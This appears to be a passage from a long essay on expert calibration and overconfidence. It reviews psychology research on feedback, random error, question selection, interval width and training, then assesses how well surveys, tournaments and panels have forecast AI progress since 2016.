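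The type of feedback also matters. Outcome feedback gives the correct answer to each question, whereas performance feedback compares a person's confidence with her results, for example by telling her that she was right on only 70% of the questions she rated at 90%. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which performance feedback improved calibration. The results for outcome feedback are mixed, and one study found that it turned overconfidence into underconfidence. A learner probably needs a running tally, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a good estimate.

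In the geopolitical tournament, forecasters regularly saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard. Their calibration improved over a season, but extra years of experience did not help. They may have had little left to learn, since their average calibration gap was only about 2 points.

### Hard questions and striking evidence

Another explanation is that overconfident experts face harder questions. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people answering two-choice quizzes were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident when they got more right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Part of it comes from the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100%. Average confidence therefore can't be lower than accuracy when people get half the questions right, or higher than accuracy when they get them all right.

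Question difficulty does not explain well why some groups of experts are better calibrated than others. The tournament's questions were hard, but its forecasters were only slightly overconfident. The Canadian intelligence analysts got 78% of their true-or-false questions about cities right, averaged over tests before and after a training course, and their confidence was 12 points too low. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 samples of people answering two-choice quizzes. The trends they found imply underconfidence of only about 1 to 3 points at that level of accuracy. The hard-easy effect therefore predicts that the analysts would be underconfident, but by much less than they were.

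Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that one cause is psychological, because people attend too much to the strength of evidence (how striking it is) and too little to its weight (how reliable it is). Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased 60% towards heads or 60% towards tails. One person sees 4 heads in 5 tosses, and another sees 12 heads in 20. The first result looks more striking because 80% of the tosses were heads, but the second makes a heads bias more likely. Each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The first person saw 3 more heads than tails, so the odds are 1.5³ to 1 and the probability of a heads bias is 77%. The second saw 4 more, so the probability is 84%.

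On this account, people are overconfident when their evidence is striking but unreliable, and underconfident when it is unremarkable but plentiful. This would explain the overconfidence of Oskamp's clinical psychologists, because a detailed life history can make a diagnosis feel certain without making it more accurate. The account could also explain the hard-easy effect, if hard questions are often ones where the striking evidence is unreliable.

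Griffin and Tversky supported their view with questions that asked people to compare American states. People were overconfident on these questions. They answered correctly 68% of the time for population, 51% for voting rates and 49% for education levels. Juslin and colleagues reply that all three figures are below 75%, and that overconfidence should appear below that level for purely statistical reasons.

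### How random error can look like bias

Anyone's stated probability contains some random error. The same person might say 70% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday, depending on what comes to mind or how she rounds. Studies of how people revise their opinions had generally found probabilities too cautious, while calibration studies had found them too extreme. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that random error alone can produce both of these seemingly contradictory patterns.

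Suppose, for example, that a woman answers 1,200 two-choice questions and her private judgement is perfectly calibrated. She is 50% sure of her answer to 400 of them and gets 200 right, 70% sure on another 400 and gets 280 right, and 90% sure on the last 400 and gets 360 right. The answer form offers only 50%, 70% and 90%, and she sometimes ticks an adjacent box by mistake. When she means 70%, she mistakenly ticks 50% as often as 90%, but when she means 50% or 90%, she can only mistakenly tick 70%. Her mistakes are unrelated to whether her answer is right.

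| Private probability | Ticks 50% | Ticks 70% | Ticks 90% | Average stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 100 | 0 | 55% |
| 70% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 70% |
| 90% | 0 | 100 | 300 | 85% |
| **Share right** | 55% | 70% | 85% | |

Suppose an expert marks 400 answers at 90%. She was 90% sure of 300 of them, and gets 270 right. She was only 70% sure of the other 100, which she marked at 90% by mistake, and gets 70 right. That makes 340 out of 400, or 85%, so her calibration curve shows 5 points of overconfidence at the top. The same slips make her look underconfident to an investigator who starts instead from the questions she had a 90% chance of getting right, because she gave those an average of 85%.

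The table also shows a hard-easy effect. On the hardest 400 questions, her average confidence is 55% and she gets 50% right, while on the easiest 400 her average confidence is 85% and she gets 90% right. Over all 1,200 questions, her confidence and accuracy both average 70%. In this case, random error flattens the calibration curve but creates a gap between average confidence and average accuracy only when most of the questions are hard or most are easy. Harvey (1997) objected that people who call overconfidence an artefact of random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. He concluded that no single theory accounted for all the influences on confidence.

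Forecasts usually use the whole scale from 0% to 100%, where random error in the judgements has the same effect as overconfidence. Events rated at 90% happen less often than stated, and events rated at 10% happen more often. The cause makes little difference to someone who only wants to use the forecasts. If a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true 85% of the time, that person can read them as 85%. The cause matters more when trying to improve the forecasts, because averaging several judgements reduces random error but not a bias that the forecasters share.

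Juslin and colleagues point to another artefact in the hard-easy effect. Researchers compare accuracy with overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy, so any error in measuring accuracy affects both. If a group is unlucky on a few questions, its measured accuracy falls and its apparent overconfidence rises by the same amount. Researchers can avoid this by measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other.

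They tried this on 17 samples from their own laboratory. In the raw data, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for each 10-point drop in accuracy. After they corrected for both this artefact and random error at the ends of the scale, the figure was 2.0 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. They advise caution because each correction rests on assumptions, and the mistakes may add up.

Juslin and colleagues say that the corrections, if they are right, refute Griffin and Tversky's theory. That seems too strong. The corrections remove much of the theory's support, but the quizzes did not vary the strength and weight of evidence separately, so they cannot show that people handle the two correctly.

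### Misleading questions

Overconfidence may also come from the way researchers choose questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that people who don't know an answer rely on clues that usually work. A German student who has to say which of two cities is larger may pick the one with a football team in the top division. In the 1988/89 season, that clue gave the right answer in 91% of the pairs of large West German cities where it applied. A student who puts about 90% on it will be well calibrated over all such pairs. But people who write quizzes like questions on which the usual clues fail, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. (Rome is, and almost everyone gets it wrong.)

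To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students 50 questions from an existing general-knowledge quiz and 300 comparisons of city populations. For the comparisons, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used every pair.

| Questions | Average confidence | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge quiz | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
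| Randomly drawn cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |

The students' average overconfidence disappeared when the questions were about randomly chosen cities, although they got only 90.8% of the answers right when they claimed to be certain. The choice of questions affected overconfidence far more than warnings or prizes did. The researchers warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered a prize for the best performance to half, but neither step reduced it.

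After each block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the quiz, these estimates were off by about one question on average, even though the students' confidence in individual answers was far too high. On the cities, where their confidence in individual answers was about right, they underestimated their score by about nine questions out of 50. The researchers suggest that people judge a total by thinking of earlier tests, which usually contain tricks.

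Griffin and Tversky objected that the city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. Juslin and colleagues checked this in their review. Average confidence was 73% both in the 95 samples with questions that researchers had selected in the usual way and in the 35 with randomly drawn questions. People got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence averaged 9 points on selected questions and 1 point on random ones. Among hard sets of equal difficulty, on which people got 65% right, it was 10 points on selected questions and 5 points on random ones.

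Random selection therefore removes nearly all the overconfidence on average, and about half of it on hard questions. Some of the remaining 5 points may be random error. Wright and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that random error explains much, but not all, of the observed miscalibration. Nearly half of the 35 random samples came from the reviewers' own laboratory, and the review covers general knowledge, not professional forecasting.

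This argument is hard to apply to expert surveys because there is no list of all future political or technical events from which to draw a random sample. Organisers choose questions that seem important and uncertain, and many of these questions are about a break with the past. Clues that are reliable in ordinary years may fail on those questions. If so, an expert who uses them will be overconfident in the survey even if she is well calibrated in her daily work.

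### Why ranges are usually too narrow

The form of the answer can affect calibration more than any of the influences above. The Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident on true-or-false questions about cities, but their 90% ranges for city populations contained the true figure only about 56% of the time, again averaged over the tests before and after training. Moore and Healy also find that overprecision, or excessive certainty that one's answers are accurate, is more persistent than the other kinds of overconfidence.

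In a 1999 study, Juslin and two colleagues traced most of the difference between formats to random error. Errors in yes-or-no probabilities go both ways and partly cancel out in the average, but errors in placing a range usually make it more likely to miss the true value. Suppose an expert's uncertainty about a quantity follows a bell curve and her 90% range is exactly the right width. If random error with the same spread as her uncertainty shifts the centre of the range, the range will contain the true value only about three-quarters of the time. The study also found a modest bias because people started at their best guess and didn't move far enough from it.

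Knowing more about a subject does not necessarily improve calibration. After training, the analysts gave slightly narrower ranges for cities they knew better, and those ranges contained the true population slightly less often. Both correlations were weak (−0.11 and −0.14).

A better question can reduce overprecision. In the usual three-point method, an expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and the researcher sets the confidence level, for example by asking for limits that will contain the truth 80% of the time. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-step version:

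1. What is the lowest value that is realistic?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the range contains the true value?

The expert gives limits that seem realistic and then judges how likely they are to contain the true value, so she no longer has to work out which limits correspond to 80%. One expert may say 60% and another 90%, so researchers have to convert the ranges to a common confidence level before comparing them.

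Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three small studies. In two, 21 and then 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% ranges from the four-step method contained the true value 68.1% of the time. Average overconfidence was 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3), which the researchers describe as a substantial improvement on earlier research.

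Comparisons with other studies can mislead, because the experts and questions differ. In the last two studies, which compared the methods directly, overconfidence was 0.61 standard deviations lower with the four-step method than with the three-point method. (This is Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large. The four-step question takes little effort to ask, but the ranges experts give in response are still too narrow on average.

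An alternative is to divide all the possible values into intervals and ask for the probability of each. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) reports that this method outperformed asking for conventional ranges. People who had used it also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% ranges, so some of the benefit carried over.

### What training achieves

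Moore and colleagues describe two early experiments that trained people to judge probabilities. One, from 1980, gave people 45 minutes of instruction and then 22 one-hour test sessions, and the other used six two-hour sessions. Both improved people's judgements somewhat, but the gains faded and carried over only partly to other tasks.

In the geopolitical tournament, a one-hour training course had a more lasting effect. It taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution. Training reduced the average gap by a little over 2 points, both for people working alone and for those in teams. This effect is small relative to the variation between forecasters (Cohen's d of a little over 0.2). Among those in teams, the difference was not statistically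 significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The tournament is still the best evidence that training can carry over to new subjects. The benefit of training lasted a whole season, across questions on many countries and kinds of event that the course could not have covered. Because forecasters were randomly assigned to the course, the benefit cannot be due to keener forecasters choosing to take it.

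The commercial course for intelligence analysts had a larger effect, but only on ranges. The analysts took six practice tests with feedback and learned to start with extremely wide ranges, to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, and to ask whether they would rather bet on their answer or on a wheel of fortune whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. Overprecision in their ranges fell by 1.17 standard deviations, but their underconfidence on true-or-false questions grew by 0.37 standard deviations.

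The improvement in ranges carried over from general knowledge in the practice questions to city populations in the tests, but it did not carry over to a different type of answer. The study can't show how long the gain lasts, because half the analysts took the second test within a day of finishing the course. It also had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from repeating the test.

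Kelly and Mandel suspect that the course made the analysts generally more cautious. The analysts learned that most people are overconfident, and the course's tables showed "slight" and "extreme" overconfidence but only "slight" underconfidence. Imagining that one is wrong also lowers confidence. Such training helps overconfident people and harms those who are already too cautious, so an organisation needs to know whether its experts are overconfident or underconfident before it pays for a course.

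A preprint dated November 2026, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, describes a much simpler kind of training. In an online experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. For the next 100, they gave their own judgement and then saw an AI system's prediction instead of the right answer. In the final phase, they worked without feedback or help.

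The AI system was right about 94% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned people to see its predictions in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. This caution was unintended and arose because the system had learned from averaged human judgements and picked up a human level of certainty. Another group saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

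Only the novices who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured by the reliability term of the Brier score, fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041. The novices had at first given nearly half the images probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90%, though they classified only about 70% correctly. The cautious system's probabilities were closer to the certainty that the novices' accuracy justified, while the well-calibrated system's were even more extreme than the novices' own.

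The other two groups show that seeing outcomes promptly does little by itself to improve calibration. Theirs did not improve after they saw 100 correct answers and then 100 predictions that were nearly always right. But they practised for only an hour, far less than a meteorologist does over a career, and nobody told them how often they had been right at each level of confidence.

The people who did improve became more cautious in general, rather than learning which images were difficult. Their ability to tell blasts from other cells improved no more than the other groups' did. The researchers tested them in the same session on the same kind of image, so it is unknown whether the improvement would last or carry over to another subject.

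## How accurate have experts been about AI progress?

In 1973 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, published a poll of 67 computer scientists on when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. The median answer was about 50 years, or the early 2020s. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts' predictions looked much like both non-experts' predictions and older predictions that had already failed.

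Forecasts about narrower achievements are easier to check than forecasts about human-level AI, because people disagree about what would count as human-level AI and many of the predicted dates for it are still to come. Researchers have collected many of these narrower forecasts since 2016.

### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

The first large set of checkable forecasts comes from a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and playing poker well enough to win the World Series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, noted that respondents expected many of these milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would be evidence of how reliable individual experts were.

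One version of the question asked how many years it would take until a task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Scoring these answers requires working out the probability they imply for a particular date. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the median answers for each task in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for the laboratory's work, so he needed the experts' probability for 5.5 years after the survey. He usually rounded this probability down, so he counted a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 as a forecast of 10%.

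By his final judgements, ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved, against about nine that the experts' answers implied.

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score is therefore (6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²)/32, or 0.21. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. But giving every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21, so the experts did no better than someone using only the base rate, although nobody knew that rate in 2016. Rounding does not explain this result, because estimating the probability at 5.5 years more exactly, by drawing straight lines between the median answers, gives a score of 0.22.

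Levermore also tested whether the experts had the general pace right. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. They were worse at predicting which tasks AI would do first. AI progressed faster than they expected in language and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. They had given at least a 50% chance to AI folding laundry as well as the best humans and beating the best players of StarCraft and Angry Birds, but Levermore judged that none of these had happened.

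The score depends heavily on a few disputed judgements. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed his mind about two tasks. He decided that AI had not beaten the very best StarCraft players, and that ChatGPT could explain the moves in a computer game well enough to count. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because the experts had given that task a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast scores the same whatever happens. The score rose to 0.21 entirely because of the ChatGPT task, which the experts had given a 10% chance.

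Other tasks were also open to dispute. One required an AI to write code for sorting a list, given only a description of the goal and some examples. The language models that could do this had been trained on plenty of sorting code, and the judges disagreed about whether that broke the rules. Levermore ruled that AI could not yet earn high marks for a history essay, because the best evidence he found was of mediocre grades. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's later essay on the same survey, counts the task as achieved in 2023. That change alone would raise Levermore's score to 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%.

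### Predicting things that had already happened

Scott Alexander's essay compares the date of each achievement with the experts' median predicted date and finds no bias in either direction. The experts predicted six tasks too early and six too late. He was impressed until he looked at the summer 2022 repeat of the survey, which asked 740 researchers the same questions in the same words. Of those researchers, 45 had also taken part in 2016.

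AI performed nine tasks sooner than the 2022 respondents expected, and none later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of AI succeeding so early. Some had happened before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Respondents also expected AI to write sorting code in 2025, but the judges concluded that it had first done so in 2021.

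When a survey asks people to predict something that has already happened, they may reasonably assume that the question means something harder. Alexander checks this explanation against five tasks that nobody had achieved when the survey closed but that ChatGPT achieved about three months later. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, about as long as other hard problems. The explanation does not apply to these five tasks, but all of them depended on the release of a single system, so they amount to little more than one surprise.

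Alexander suspects that respondents partly choose a distance from the present that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten years for a moderately hard task. Their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys if they had done only this, and not at all if they had held to fixed dates. The median shift was three years. Respondents with this habit will look accurate whenever moderately hard tasks happen to take five to ten years, as many did after 2016. It produced large errors in 2022 because many of the tasks were months away or already done.

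This suggests that the good result of 2016 was partly due to luck. It may also mean that many respondents had never considered the individual tasks, since a specialist in computer vision may not know what poker programs can do.

### Benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad

Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI systems, are easier to judge than forecasts of whether AI can write a good essay. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to get 12.7% right by June 2022 and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual result was about 50%.

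In a follow-up for 2023, Steinhardt also recorded his own forecasts. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a result that low or lower. The result on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, fell at his 66th percentile. He therefore slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes forecasters as underestimating progress again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that he and the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated in these contests. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

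The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts and superforecasters on a wider range of questions. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about topics such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

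Four of the outcomes concerned what AI could do. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened. (QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.)

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
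| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The experts' advantage may come less from insight into AI than from a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly, since the same tendency made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

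Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual in either group was less accurate than two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks, but it did well overall because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur or about things that change slowly.

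Combining the participants' answers helped a great deal. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change. It did not beat the extended trend. (Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to people's views on long-term risks, which is a separate problem.)

### The 2025 survey

Superforecasters underestimated progress in the benchmark contests, but people who follow AI closely did well in a survey at the start of 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media account. Epoch AI, a research institute, published the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of the forecasters reported some professional or academic experience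 of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, which makes them unlike most expert panels.

| Question | Level shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
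| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The organisers raised some of the starting levels during the survey, after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters overestimated both public concern and progress on software repairs, and greatly underestimated revenue. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

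The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the final result partly by chance, because low forecasts made before the o3 announcement and high ones made afterwards largely cancelled out. o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the earlier forecasts was roughly 30% below the final result, while the median of the later ones was about 10% above it.

Some errors had nothing to do with judging technology. The revenue question started from a figure for OpenAI that was four months old, and Epoch AI estimates that the true starting point was $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the miss. On Cybench, some forecasters were predicting what companies would report as well as what AI could do, because they thought companies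 would avoid publishing high computer security scores, which would suggest an ability to carry out attacks.

Respondents could also give an 80% range for the benchmarks, revenue and public concern, and roughly a third did so. The share of ranges that contained the true value was lowest for revenue (58%) and highest for SWE-bench Verified (87%). Across all 906 valid ranges it was about 77%, close to 80% and far better than the usual laboratory result for 90% ranges. But those ranges covered only seven outcomes, so one more surprise like revenue would have lowered the figure noticeably. Respondents who gave a range may also have thought harder than the rest. Some point forecasts for RE-Bench exceeded the maximum possible score, which suggests that those respondents had not looked closely at the test.

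Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, found much narrower ranges when he asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for ranges that readers were 90% sure would contain the right answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) analyses these ranges before any outcome is known. On one question, readers forecast what share of the other contestants the best AI would beat in a programming competition. Their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half will miss the right answer, whatever it turns out to be.

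Carlini's readers disagreed so much that at least half of them must be wrong, even though each claimed to be 90% sure. This disagreement is evidence that their ranges were too narrow, which usually cannot be shown until the outcomes are known. A group of well-calibrated people could be unlucky together on a single question, but Carlini reports similar overconfidence on all the questions, and luck cannot explain a pattern that would hold whatever happened. His analysis cannot show whether readers expected too much or too little from AI.

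### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The surveys discussed so far asked whoever was willing to answer, at a single point in time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that follows the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer a new set of questions every month. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations averaging 92 words.

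For most quantities, panellists give a middle value and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the result. Checking whether about half of these ranges contain the result tests the panel's calibration. Most comparisons so far use only the middle values, so they show whether the panel expected too much or too little, but not whether it was well calibrated.

In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), so it exceeded most of the experts' forecasts for 2030 in just over a year.

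In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the length of tasks that AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR, which tests AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best result when the round opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

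That result had already passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months to go. The experts might still have turned out right if progress had stopped there. The round also reversed the usual order of the groups, as the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

Checking forecasts before their deadline reveals the ones that were too low before the ones that were too high. Once AI passes 3.4 hours, a forecast of 3.4 hours for December is known to be too low, but a forecast of 20 hours can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. An early tally will therefore find more forecasts that were too low than too high, even if the forecasters weren't biased in either direction. The FrontierMath result is harder to explain this way, because AI passed the panel's 2030 forecast more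 than four years early.

The panel's forecast of AI use at work also looked too low, possibly because of the data it was given. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that they had shown panellists a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of a study. A later version implied about 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, AI use grew by about 40% when the panel had expected it to double, so the panel overestimated growth even though its forecast of the level was too low.

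### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader would have done well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

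He gives several examples. AI passed 50% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above every group's average. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet formally confirmed it.

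The 2025 panel did better than those researchers on mathematics. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the solution holds up, it will support that forecast, though it came much sooner than most panellists probably expected.

The weakness of Todd's comparison is that he chose the forecasts after seeing how things had turned out. He took them from an article he had written in 2025 and from panel questions he had answered himself. Most concern benchmark scores and revenue, which rose very fast. He also includes employment and economic output, where he notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect by 2026. But the groups could have ranked differently if he had included more questions on robots or the wider economy.

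The favourable verdict on company leaders needs particular caution because it is a rule of thumb rather than a score. For example, something promised in six months that takes 18 has taken three times as long. Their boldest claims also remain untested. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of the main AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast overall, though it set the leading company's revenue too low. Todd cites one estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

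Todd's own record shows how hard it is to judge a forecaster from a few results. Of the five panel forecasts he tallies, three are within his ranges so far and two were far too low. He blames the misses mainly on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last. He often chose a number halfway between the slow and fast trends, and the fast one continued.

### Many milestones, one trend

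Todd's compromise may have been a sensible forecast even though it turned out wrong, and the same could be true of a whole survey. Suppose a survey asks about 30 milestones over the next ten years. Each milestone has a 50% chance of happening if research goes fast and a 10% chance if it goes slowly. Fast and slow are equally likely, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be, so the right probability for every milestone is 30%.

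A forecaster who gives each of 30 milestones a 30% chance expects nine to happen. But about 15 will happen in a fast decade and about three in a slow one, so her probabilities will usually look too low or too high by about 20 percentage points, even though nobody could have given better ones. Her forecasts would be perfectly calibrated over many decades, but a survey covers only one.

Statisticians express this loss of evidence as an effective number of independent tests. For n milestones with a correlation of r between any two, it is:

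effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the example, the shared chance is always 0.2 above or below its average of 0.3, so r is 0.2²/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.19. For estimating the forecaster's average error, the 30 milestones are therefore equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.19) independent ones, or fewer than five. Asking about a thousand milestones would raise this effective number only to a little over five.

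Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because one underlying capability affects them all. Similar correlation among the four AI outcomes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would make its results less surprising. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' average probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be overwhelming evidence against their forecasts. If a single fast trend would produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave to the olympiad result. The superforecasters would still have missed badly, but their error would be more like one wrong belief about the pace of AI than four separate mistakes.

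A shared belief that AI will advance slowly produces a directional error, in which most forecasts miss on the same side. Forecasts can have this error without being miscalibrated, and can be miscalibrated without having it. For example, a forecaster's 80% ranges might contain the result 80% of the time, as they should, but be too low every time they miss. Moving her ranges upwards would help, but widening them would not.

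Forecasts on Metaculus show the opposite pattern. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found only weak, inconclusive evidence of bias in either direction. But among 16 questions in that review that asked for a number, only two results fell within the crowd's middle 50% range, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, chance alone would produce two or fewer about once in 480 tries. Some results showed slower progress than expected and others faster, so these forecasters needed wider ranges more than a different view of the trend.

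There is fairly strong evidence that forecasts of AI capabilities since 2021 have been too low. The typical forecast was too low in Steinhardt's first contest, the 2022 survey, the tournament and the expert panel, which used different people and questions. These four results are not independent, though, because they cover overlapping years of the same rapid advance. The error was smallest among people who followed the field closely and forecast only a year ahead, as in the 2025 survey. None of these studies has enough independent outcomes to show how well calibrated AI experts would be over several periods of fast and slow progress.

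## Does an expert's own confidence rating show who is more reliable?

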